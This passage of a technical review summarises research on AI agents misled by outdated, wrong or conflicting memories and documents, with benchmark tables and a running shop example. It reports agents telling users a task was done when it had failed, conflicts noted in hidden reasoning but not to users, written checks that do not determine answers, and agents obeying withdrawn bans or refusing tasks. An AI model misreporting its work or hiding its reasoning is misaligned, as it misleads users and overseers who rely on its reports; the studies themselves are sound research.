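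The researchers first gave the models multiple-choice questions from this set and two older benchmarks, and asked for a short justification with each answer. In most cases the models chose the document's wrong answer. About a third of the responses mentioned a conflict. Models that mentioned one were much more likely to keep the right answer, but this doesn't show that mentioning it helps, because a model that knows the subject well is more likely both to notice and mention the conflict and to answer correctly.

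Luo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In silent adoption, the more common kind, the model follows the document without noting any conflict. In flagged adoption, which they saw most often in Gemini and Qwen, it points out the conflict and follows the document anyway.

Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen mentioned conflicts considerably more often in their reasoning than in the justification they gave the user. Many chat services hide the reasoning, so their users wouldn't learn of conflicts mentioned only there. Claude mentioned more conflicts in the justification than in its reasoning.

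The researchers then put the documents into realistic requests, such as drafting a leaflet for patients. Models detected nearly all conflicts in the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of those in the most plausible ones. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the false claim, while Claude more often refused the task. Claude and GPT-5.4 were more careful when the stakes were higher, while the other models were about as careful with a private note as with an official leaflet. The models occasionally reported a conflict when the document was right, so the detection rates include some false alarms.

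Silent adoption would be the harder failure for the shop's developers to diagnose, because the agent would write a rejected date and its message to the customer wouldn't show that an old lesson was the reason. If the harness recorded which memories it inserted, a developer could at least look for the cause.

### Making the model check for a conflict

Chen and colleagues tested whether a model handles conflicts better if it has to spell them out. Their prompting method, Context-Driven Decomposition, has the model follow five steps: state the answer the text supports, state its own answer, compare the two, find the claim that causes any conflict and judge it against established facts, then decide.

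The harshest test used 500 questions on which people commonly hold false beliefs, with the most common misconception placed in the prompt as if it were a retrieved document. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 15 percent correctly with an ordinary prompt and 62 percent with the five steps. The test didn't include a run without the document, so it isn't clear how much of the accuracy lost to the misconception the five steps recovered.

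A larger test used 2,250 questions, each with an original passage and an altered one:

| Gemini 2.5 Flash, percent correct | Altered passage | Original passage |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 44.7 | |
| Ordinary prompt | 63.0 | 84.9 |
| Instruction to override the passage if it contradicts established facts | 73.5 | Not reported |
| Five steps | 78.1 | 67.2 |

The instruction alone achieved about two thirds of the five steps' gain on altered passages. The five steps also cost 17.7 points when the passage was right, because the model more often argued itself out of a good source. If a share p of the passages is wrong, the average effect is

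15.1 × p − 17.7 × (1 − p)

which is positive only when p is above 17.7 / 32.8, or 54 percent. A store in which more than half the memories are wrong needs replacing, so checking every memory this way would rarely pay. Checking only suspicious ones might, but when Chen and colleagues tried a filter that picked out 30 percent of cases, it did only one point better than picking them at random would have done.

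The written check may not determine the answer. When the researchers inserted into the model's reasoning a statement that it would trust the text completely and that there was no conflict, Gemini's score fell from 78.1 to 28.0 percent. The scores of three Claude models hardly changed, although the five steps had raised them by 2 to 5 points. A developer who reads such a check to find out why the agent followed a memory may therefore be misled.

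### Memories that contradict each other

The experiments so far set one text against the model's knowledge. A store that grows over months also accumulates texts that contradict one another. Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemConflict*, tested six memory systems on simulated conversations with 12 users, each covering four years in about 52 sessions. They built in three types of contradiction:

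- In a dynamic conflict, the user's situation changes, for example through a move to another city, and the newer memory is right.
- In a static conflict, the user states a fact that can't change, such as a birthplace, and later states a different one. The benchmark counts the earlier statement as true.
- In a conditional conflict, both memories are right in different circumstances, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening.

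Failure memories can conflict in the same ways. The refund tool's new version makes an earlier lesson outdated. A random outage may produce a lesson that contradicts a sound one. The refund and courier tools need different formats, so each lesson is right only for its own tool. No simple rule such as "the newest memory wins" resolves all three conflicts.

| Percent | Correct, dynamic | Correct, static | Correct, conditional | Static contradictions recognised |
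|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 36.0 | 26.4 | 71.2 | 25.0 |
| LangMem | 49.7 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 20.8 |
| Letta | 39.6 | 22.2 | 84.4 | 20.3 |
| MemOS | 37.9 | 43.8 | 84.5 | 23.6 |
| Mem0 | 12.2 | 19.4 | 76.7 | 15.3 |
| Memobase | 40.6 | 41.7 | 24.3 | 6.9 |

LangMem did best when the newest memory was right and did badly on the other two types, as one would expect from a system that readily updates its store. No system recognised more than a quarter of the static contradictions. Memobase answered 41.7 percent of the static questions correctly but recognised only 6.9 percent of the contradictions, so it probably gave most of its right answers without recognising the contradiction.

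The static questions are partly unfair. When a user names two different birthplaces, the second might be a correction, and the sensible response may be to ask which is right. But each question has a single right answer, so a system that asked would presumably fail. The conditional questions are easier than they sound. Each names a preference and asks when it applies, and only one memory mentions that preference, so the system hardly has to choose between memories.

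Retrieval failures explain only part of the errors. On dynamic conflicts, LangMem placed the right memory among its top three results 78.4 percent of the time but answered correctly 49.7 percent of the time, so in many cases the model had the right memory in its prompt and still gave the wrong answer.

### Old preferences beside new ones

*MemSyco-Bench* examines this failure more closely in one of its five tasks, where a user states a preference and later replaces it, and the agent should follow the newer one. With the small model Qwen3-8B and the memory system Mem0, the agent was right on 52 of 98 questions (53 percent) when Mem0 retrieved only the newer preference, and on 62 of 235 (26 percent) when it retrieved both. Another memory system, A-Mem, retrieved both preferences for nearly every question, and the agent was right 24 percent of the time.

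The Mem0 comparison isn't controlled, because the two groups contain different questions. Mem0 may have dropped the old preference mainly where the change was obvious, and those questions would be easier anyway. With the whole conversation in the prompt and no memory system, the stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, answered 77.7 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 27.8 percent for Qwen. Adding a memory system lowered DeepSeek's score in several cases, to 56.9 percent with Mem0 and 51.4 percent with LightMem.

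An old preference can still affect an answer after the agent has recognised the new one. In one example, a user who used to be interested in texts and rhythms from the Pacific Islands now asks for material on Indian classical music. The agent recommends suitable material but ties it to the Pacific Islands. The benchmark doesn't measure how often this happens, and mentioning an outdated preference does less damage than acting on it. In a tool call, though, a partly outdated answer can fail completely. If the shop's agent writes the day first but keeps another detail that only the old tool required, the new tool may reject the call.

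In another task, the user prefers one AI model because it is familiar, but test results in the conversation show that another does the job better. With the whole conversation in the prompt, Qwen followed the evidence in fewer than 1 percent of cases and DeepSeek in 59.7 percent. With LightMem, DeepSeek's figure fell to 4.3 percent. With Qwen, LightMem retrieved the preference without the test results in 89 percent of cases.

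The researchers also added a general warning to the prompt, telling DeepSeek not to let preferences override evidence. This raised its score on conflicts with evidence by 31.6 points when it had the whole conversation and by 9.8 points with A-Mem, but lowered its score by 13 to 21 points on questions where it should have used the preferences. Asking "Are you sure?" after the answer, which signals doubt without indicating which source to trust, lowered the average score in every setting, by 10 to 28 points.

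### Stating which source has priority

A more specific instruction may avoid this trade-off. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, studied coding agents that extend an existing program. These agents face the same choice between earlier practice and a new request, although the earlier practice comes from the project's existing code instead of a stored memory.

Four agents had to add a function to a small web service. The tests accepted either choice for some details, such as whether the service returns a task's number as 1 or as the text "1". In a project without similar code, the agents chose the same default for each detail in 359 of 360 runs. When all the existing code did the opposite, they followed it in 359 of 360 runs.

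Which code the agents followed depended on where it was. When three files used a different pattern from the rest of the project, the agents adopted it in 347 of 360 runs if the files were for the same part of the service, but in 13 if they belonged to a neighbouring part. One well-placed file could also have more influence than two others. In one setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied a naming style in 11 of 15 runs when it appeared in a single file, but never when it appeared in the two other files instead. If stored examples work the same way, the number of similar memories in a prompt won't by itself predict what an agent does.

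The researchers then set all the existing code against the choice they wanted and gave two agents, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol, different kinds of guidance:

| Guidance in the task | Runs that made the wanted choice and passed the tests (of 60) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A code example of the wanted choice | 38 |
| A written rule | 59 |
| The rule and the example | 60 |

The rule required the agent to return task numbers as text and included the sentence "This instruction takes precedence over the ID representations used by existing handlers." The example was a line of code with no statement about its priority. GPT-6 Sol followed the example in all 30 of its runs, so all 22 failures came from Sonnet, which treated the example as one more pattern among several. The rule worked in 60 of 60 runs when placed in the task description and in 60 of 60 when placed in the project's rule file. In four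 real open-source projects, a rule in that file raised success from 0 to 117 of 120 runs.

Every written rule in the experiment both named the wanted choice and stated that it had priority. A rule that only named the choice might have worked as well, but the experiment didn't test one. The task was also short, with one decision in one new function, whereas McMillan's agents followed their rule less often as a session went on.

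Still, the result is consistent with other evidence that a clear instruction can determine which source a model follows. Tang and colleagues' instruction to give the current text priority worked nearly as well as MemTrim. Jeripity Venkata's models switched sources when the prompt named the one to use, though Llama and DeepSeek often didn't when told to use their own knowledge.

Which source should have priority depends on what the two sources are. Always following the current text would solve the problem of the replaced refund tool, but it would also make an agent accept a false claim in a retrieved document, as Gemini did with the common misconceptions. The shop could use a narrower rule that follows a tool's current description when it disagrees with a stored lesson about how to call the tool. The rule should not give every error message the same priority, because a tool that fails at random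 would then override a sound lesson. No experiment has yet tested such priority rules on stored failure memories.

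## What a wrong or outdated memory does over a task of many steps

An outdated memory can do more harm in a task of many steps than in a single answer, because each step starts from the result of the one before. Suppose the shop's agent has a stored lesson that reads "when a refund fails, give store credit instead", but the developers have since repaired the refund tool. The agent reads the lesson and issues credit without trying the tool. The lesson is still in the prompt when the customer objects, so the agent may offer more credit. To fix this, it has to notice that the credit was a mistake, cancel it, and then send the refund.

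In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen and colleagues call these three stages entry, propagation and recovery. Entry is when a memory first changes what the agent does. Propagation is the memory's effect on later steps, and recovery is the agent's return to a course that solves the task.

They tested the stages on websites from WebArena, using short memories they wrote themselves. Each memory had a part on what to do and a part on what not to do. For posting a product review, the helpful memory sent the agent to the product's page. The wrong memory sent it to the account dashboard and warned against the product page, because the review form there "often fails to load". No such failure had happened, although the warning reads like a lesson from one. They used a third memory, about a different task on the same site, to test whether extra text alone does harm.

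The agent saw a memory with the same wording at the first step only (early), at every step (persistent), or from the third step on (late), so any difference came from the timing. The persistent condition was the only one in which wrong memories hurt all five models. It lowered the success rate of Qwen3.5-27B by 20.8 points and that of Gemini 3 Flash by 14.9. The Qwen model's loss was 2.4 times its loss in the early condition, so much of the harm came from rereading the memory. Late memories had little effect, perhaps because a typical run lasted only about seven steps and the agent had already chosen its route.

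### How often agents comply and what it costs

To find out whether an agent followed the wrong advice, the researchers had a language model compare its first action with its first action without memory. An agent complied if its first action carried out the first step of the advice. The cost is the damage per compliance:

damage per compliance = average of (y⁰ − yᶜ) over the tasks where the agent complied

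Here y⁰ is 1 if the agent solved the task without memory and 0 if it didn't, and yᶜ is the same for the run with the wrong memory. I have converted the published success rates into numbers of tasks:

| Model | Complied | Solved without memory | Solved with wrong memory | Damage (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 47 of 75 (63%) | 11 | 10 | 2.1 | −10.6 to 14.9 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 42 of 67 (63%) | 16 | 13 | 7.1 | −4.8 to 19.1 |
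| Qwen3.5-9B | 53 of 77 (69%) | 14 | 9 | 9.4 | −3.8 to 22.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54 of 75 (72%) | 25 | 15 | 18.5 | 3.7 to 33.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51 of 77 (66%) | 25 | 12 | 25.5 | 11.8 to 39.2 |

The models complied about equally often, but those that did best without memory lost the most. The researchers call this the compliance trap. Only the intervals for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B exclude zero, so the other three losses could be due to chance. The pattern is also partly arithmetic, since a model that solves 11 tasks without memory can't lose more than 11.

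The choice of tasks makes the damage look larger than it would normally be, particularly for the Qwen models. The researchers kept only the 77 tasks whose outcome changed when one of the two Qwen models saw a helpful or wrong memory at the first step. They didn't use Gemini to choose the tasks, so its 18.5 points are better evidence than Qwen's 25.5.

Ordinary retrieval had a much smaller effect. Across the 684 WebArena tasks tested, with memories generated from the agent's own runs, success fell by 1.9 points for Qwen3.5-9B and rose by 1.7 for Qwen3.5-27B. With a threshold meant to remove less relevant memories, the two models scored 2.3 and 1.7 points lower than without memory. These are net changes, so larger gains and regressions may have cancelled out. Stronger models did not always lose more. The largest model in the older Gemma 3 family lost 3.4 points, but the larger Qwen model gained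 1.7.

### Browser tasks with a built-in trap

The researchers then built 231 longer browser tasks, typically of 15 steps, and designed the trap into them. They named the set MemTrapBench, but it is unrelated to the benchmark of that name by Wang, Luo and colleagues. In one task, the agent must refund a customer to a particular destination. The wrong memory is advice to use the prominent orange "Refund" button, along with a false claim that the system picks the destination automatically. In another, the memory is advice to ignore a choice that the website then explicitly requires.

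| Change in success (points) | Without memory (%) | Helpful memory | Wrong memory | Memory for another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8 | +25.5 | −9.5 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1 | +29.9 | −10.8 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5 | +30.7 | −21.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.9 | +29.4 | −26.0 | −1.7 |

With the wrong memory, each of the three open models solved 3 of the 231 tasks. They lost nearly everything they could do before, so the stronger models lost more only because they started with higher scores. A memory for another task had little effect, so the harm came from the wrong memory's content, not from the extra text.

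The wrong memory changed the open models' first action in only 0.4 to 7.8 percent of these runs. It took effect later, when the agent reached the page that the advice was about, so a developer who checks only the first action would miss the effect. The published intervals for damage per compliance on these tasks supposedly cover only runs whose first action changed. That doesn't fit such low percentages, so the overall losses in the table are more reliable.

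A further experiment on 32 of the tasks tested what makes a wrong memory so harmful. Qwen3.5-27B solved about 66 percent of them without memory and 12.5 percent with a wrong memory that named real buttons. It solved 40.6 percent when the researchers replaced those names with names of buttons that didn't exist, 31.2 percent when they kept the real names but added three wrong memories from other tasks, and 62.5 percent when they made both changes. The memory did the most harm when the agent could carry out its advice exactly as written, so the precise detail that makes a correct lesson useful also makes a wrong one more harmful.

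Moving the memory from the system prompt to the end of each page description changed the harm from a bad memory by at most half a point, but it cut the benefit of a helpful memory for Qwen3.5-27B from 30.7 to 14.7 points. Giving memories a less prominent place is therefore a poor defence against bad ones.

### Undoing a wrong step

Agents often returned to something like their normal behaviour without solving the task. Of the runs with wrong memories, 45 to 61 percent later returned to actions that matched the run without memory, though only 1.3 percent succeeded. The researchers explain that an early mistake, such as submitting the wrong form, may be impossible to reverse. But the runs without memory also failed on at least 77 percent of the tasks, so an agent that returned to the same actions was often following a run that had failed too. Agents also departed from the runs without memory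 about as often when the memory was irrelevant, which suggests that many of the departures were not caused by wrong advice.

Going back to an earlier state is difficult even when no memory is involved. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. When an agent failed a task, it could resume from an earlier point in the same run. With the same number of retries, resuming partway solved more tasks than starting over, and the advantage was greatest when the agent had few retries.

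Agents rarely returned to an earlier state on their own. When the researchers explicitly told a model to restore a particular earlier state, it succeeded more than ten times as often. They judged a restoration by replaying the remaining actions of a successful run and checking whether the task still came out right. Comparing screenshots is not enough, because a hidden settings file may have changed while the screen looks the same. An inaccurate restoration could leave the agent worse off.

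*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that correcting the text in a prompt doesn't repair the environment, and that claims from an abandoned path may become false after the environment is rolled back. In the shop, once the agent has cancelled the credit, the note "the customer has been compensated" is wrong. If it stays in the prompt, the agent may close the case without sending the refund.

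### A tool that changes without notice

In those experiments, the researchers wrote the incorrect memories themselves. A correct memory can also become wrong when a tool changes, and the agent may get no error message. *Experience Rot* tested six models on a small calendar, task list and mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail.

In one case, an agent scheduled an event and listed the participants in a field called `attendees`. The service then renamed the field to `guests`. For the next event, the agent had the new tool definition in its prompt but wrote `attendees` again. The service accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and stored an event without participants. The agent told the user that the event was scheduled.

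The shop could have the same problem if its refund tool switched from day-first to month-first dates. The tool would reject 25-03-2026 because there is no twenty-fifth month, but it would accept 04-03-2026 and record 3 April instead of 4 March. The agent would see an error only for the first date, and the second would appear to have been recorded correctly.

Agents had either no experience, experience from a successful earlier task on the current version, or experience from a successful earlier task on the other version. Experience mattered most when the documentation was incomplete, for example when it listed priorities from 1 to 4 but not which was highest. Agents then succeeded on 63 percent of tasks without experience, 100 percent with valid experience and 23 percent with out-of-date experience. With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded on 88 to 100 percent of tasks,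 depending on the type of change, while those with out-of-date experience succeeded on 26 to 49 percent.

When only the documentation listed the right fields, every agent without experience searched it before its first change, but agents with experience did so in at most 6 percent of runs, whether or not the experience was still valid. With complete documentation, 347 of the 348 failed runs after a change ended with the agent reporting that the task was done.

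These tasks were possible without any memory, so a developer might simply delete the old experience. The researchers therefore also designed tasks that depend on it. In the first request the user says that two people are "my review panel", and in the second asks for an event with the review panel. Without the first task, agents succeeded on 3 to 10 percent. They stored the experience in four ways:

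| Form of the stored experience | Success when valid (%) | Success when out of date (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 100 | 47 |
| A memory file the agent wrote | 99 | 72 |
| The three entries of that file that best match the request | 96 | 76 |
| A reusable script, with the agent's notes | 91 | 61 |

With out-of-date experience, the agents still invited the right people in 95 to 100 percent of runs. They failed because they used the old interface, which their notes often recorded along with the names. Notes did less harm than the full conversation, and agents with notes searched the documentation more often. The researchers didn't test why. One possible reason is the copying that Gumaan measured, since the full conversation contains the exact old call.

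More experience made the problem worse. With one, three and ten earlier tasks in the conversation, success after a change was 46, 33 and 26 percent, while the share of agents that searched the documentation fell from 4 percent to zero. Every success adds another example of the old call and gives no reason to doubt it. Growing trust would even be sensible if the tool stayed the same. A classic estimate, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance that the next call works after n successes at

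(n + 1) / (n + 2)

which is 67 percent after one success, 80 after three and 92 after ten. The rule assumes that the chance never changes, and an update breaks that assumption. It is only an analogy, since the experiment doesn't establish how the models came to rely on their experience.

Announcing that the service had been updated raised the success rate only from 46 to 50 percent. An instruction to read the documentation first raised it to 99 percent when placed next to the request, but lowered it to 29 percent when placed in the system prompt. This instruction did not help when the documentation lacked the answer. The most dependable remedy was an instruction to read back the stored result before reporting success. With it, the success rate was 91 percent with complete documentation and 69 percent with incomplete documentation, but it required more than twice as many model calls as a task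 with valid experience.

Agents also copied checks from their history. When the researchers wrote the earlier task themselves and included a step that read back the result, agents succeeded on 88 percent of tasks after a change, compared with 46 percent when the history contained the agents' own earlier task. A memory that stores the check along with the call may therefore stay useful longer than one that stores only the call.

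### Bans that outlive their reason

An outdated ban is harder to detect than an outdated method, because an agent that obeys the ban never tries the forbidden action and so never finds out that the ban is unnecessary. An agent that uses the old field at least produces an event that someone can inspect.

Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, tested how six models, among them Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, handle an outdated memory. An agent managing a business inherited six one-line memories and could look up the source records of two before deciding. According to one memory, a discount had driven customers away and must not be used again. A newer record withdrew that ban, and a competitor's price cut then made the discount attractive. If the agent looked up the memory's source, it would also see the newer record.

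The agents looked up the ban's source in about one run in five, and 116 of 150 decisions (77 percent) followed the withdrawn ban. When the researcher removed the ban from the memory but left the positive result, agents looked up its source in about two thirds of runs. A firm prohibition seems to discourage the check that would show it is outdated.

The agents usually followed the correction once they saw it. When the harness replaced one of their two chosen lookups with the ban's source, 145 of 150 decisions followed the current record, compared with 34 of 150 before. This required the researcher to know which memory was outdated, but in a similar test, a general instruction to prefer checking memories that "state a limit on a candidate direction" worked about as well. Without that instruction, agents given four lookups instead of two checked the ban in 88.7 percent of runs.

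The scenario guarantees that one ban is outdated, so it doesn't measure how often bans become outdated in practice. But it closely matches the situation of preventive rules, and it suggests an easy change for developers to try. The shop could have its agent look up the source of any rule that forbids the action it would otherwise take, at least before refusing a customer.

### Four ways that coding memories mislead

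In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for errors caused by memory in real software projects. Before attempting each bug report from SWE-bench Verified, the agent worked through earlier tasks from the same project, and a memory system stored what the agent learned. The agent was Claude Code running DeepSeek's V4 Flash model. The study tested five memory systems with three kinds of history: related tasks only, related and unrelated tasks, and a longer stretch of the project's development.

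Seventy-six of the tasks were ones that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. The researchers read the failed runs on these tasks and attributed a failure to memory only if a memory had visibly shaped the wrong decision or edit. They found 115 such failures and sorted them into four types, which can overlap:

| Type | What the agent does | Example from the shop (constructed) |
|---|---|---|
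| Compatibility mismatch | Uses a memory whose assumptions don't hold | Follows a lesson about the old refund tool after its replacement |
| Misapplied transfer | Applies an old solution to the wrong part or stage | Uses the refund tool's date format in a courier booking |
| Scope expansion | Extends an old solution further than the task needs | Corrects one date, then rewrites the dates on every order |
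| Failure to revise | Keeps to the memory despite evidence against it | Sends the same format again after the courier tool rejects it |

Misapplied transfer was the most common failure with every kind of history, and it often occurred after the agent had found the right file. Compatibility mismatch occurred most often when all the earlier tasks were related, so choosing relevant memories doesn't eliminate it. Failure to revise was the rarest. Most failures therefore began with a poor fit between the memory and the task, though checking the fit at each edit might have caught them.

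If the count covers every run of these tasks, which would be 3,420 runs, memory visibly caused a failure in about 3 percent. That rate is small, but the agent had little to gain from memory on these tasks. On a sample of 50 tasks that the agent usually solved, memory systems with related history turned failure into success in an average of 3.4 percent of runs and success into failure in 2.5 percent. With unrelated tasks added to the history, the rates were 3.2 and 3.7 percent. Repeated runs without memory could also produce such nearly equal figures.

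The benefit was larger on 133 tasks that the agent usually failed, where success rose from 35.3 percent to as much as 42.6 percent. In a broader comparison on 150 tasks, 29 memory systems had success rates from 46.0 to 52.7 percent, compared with 47.8 percent without memory. Each system had only one run, so their ranking means little. The study used one agent and one model, and a stronger model might judge more accurately which memories fit.

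### Choosing what to show at each step

If a wrong memory does more harm the longer it stays in the prompt, a harness could reduce the harm by inserting memories later or removing them sooner. Chen and colleagues tried running the agent without memory first and retrying with a helpful memory only after a failure. On the 77 WebArena tasks, Qwen3.5-27B solved 50.6 percent this way, compared with 41.6 percent when it had the memory from the start. On the browser tasks, the two methods did about equally well for that model (53.7 and 53.2 percent), and the smaller Qwen model did worse with the retry.

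Like Self-Direction, this method protects tasks that the agent solves unaided, and it needs an equally reliable report of failure. The experiment used only helpful memories, so it doesn't show what happens when the retry brings in a wrong one. A warning to verify before acting is simpler, but it also made Qwen3.5-27B ignore good advice. On the browser tasks, it reduced the harm from wrong memories by 17.2 points and the benefit from helpful ones by 11.0 points. If those figures held elsewhere, the warning would help overall only when more than 39 percent of memories were wrong.

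*MemArbiter* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses again at each step what the agent should see. It splits the history of the current task into single facts and sorts them into five groups: the goal, the present state, constraints, past attempts, and reference facts such as where an object is. It then estimates which groups and facts matter for the step, and shows each fact in full, shows a short version, or hides it. It also takes earlier steps into account, so a fact doesn't vanish just because it was briefly irrelevant.

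They tested it on the 134 household tasks of ALFWorld with Qwen3.6-27B, against two simpler methods with the same amount of room in the prompt. One kept the most recent history. The other retrieved the past observations that shared the most words with the current situation. These are the results with room for 500 tokens of memory:

| | MemArbiter | Retrieval by shared words | Most recent history |
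|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved (of 134) | 111 | 83 | 68 |
| Failed actions that the agent repeated at once (%) | 26.7 | 47.1 | 80.8 |
| Failed actions followed by one that worked (%) | 59.9 | 41.7 | 18.5 |

The last two rows cover only the 29 tasks on which the agent had at least one failed action under all three methods. An action "worked" if the environment carried it out, whether or not it helped with the task. With room for 750 tokens, MemArbiter solved 124 tasks and the other two methods solved 90 and 70, so extra room helped more when the system chose well what to put there.

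The recent history contained the failed actions, while the retrieved lines contained only observations. The gap between those two methods would fit Gumaan's finding that a failed call in the prompt makes a repeat more likely, although the methods also differ in other ways. After a failure, MemArbiter gave slightly more of its space to past attempts, 32.7 percent instead of 29.4. Dong and colleagues don't claim that this caused the better recovery. The agent solved 99 tasks when they removed the part that takes earlier steps into account, and 88 when they gave each group a fixed share of the space.

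MemArbiter's advantage shrank when a stronger model chose the actions. GPT-5.4 solved 112 tasks with MemArbiter, 98 with the recent history and 95 with retrieval. Each setup had only one run, in one environment. Sorting the facts also takes extra model calls.

MemArbiter manages what an agent has learned during one task, and nobody has yet used it for lessons from earlier tasks. It could hide the refund lesson while the agent books a courier and bring it back for the next refund. However, its rules keep constraints in the prompt until they are completed, replaced or invalidated. If MemArbiter filed "never write dates day-first" as a constraint, the rule would stay in the prompt during the courier booking, at least until a rejected call gave MemArbiter a reason to drop it.
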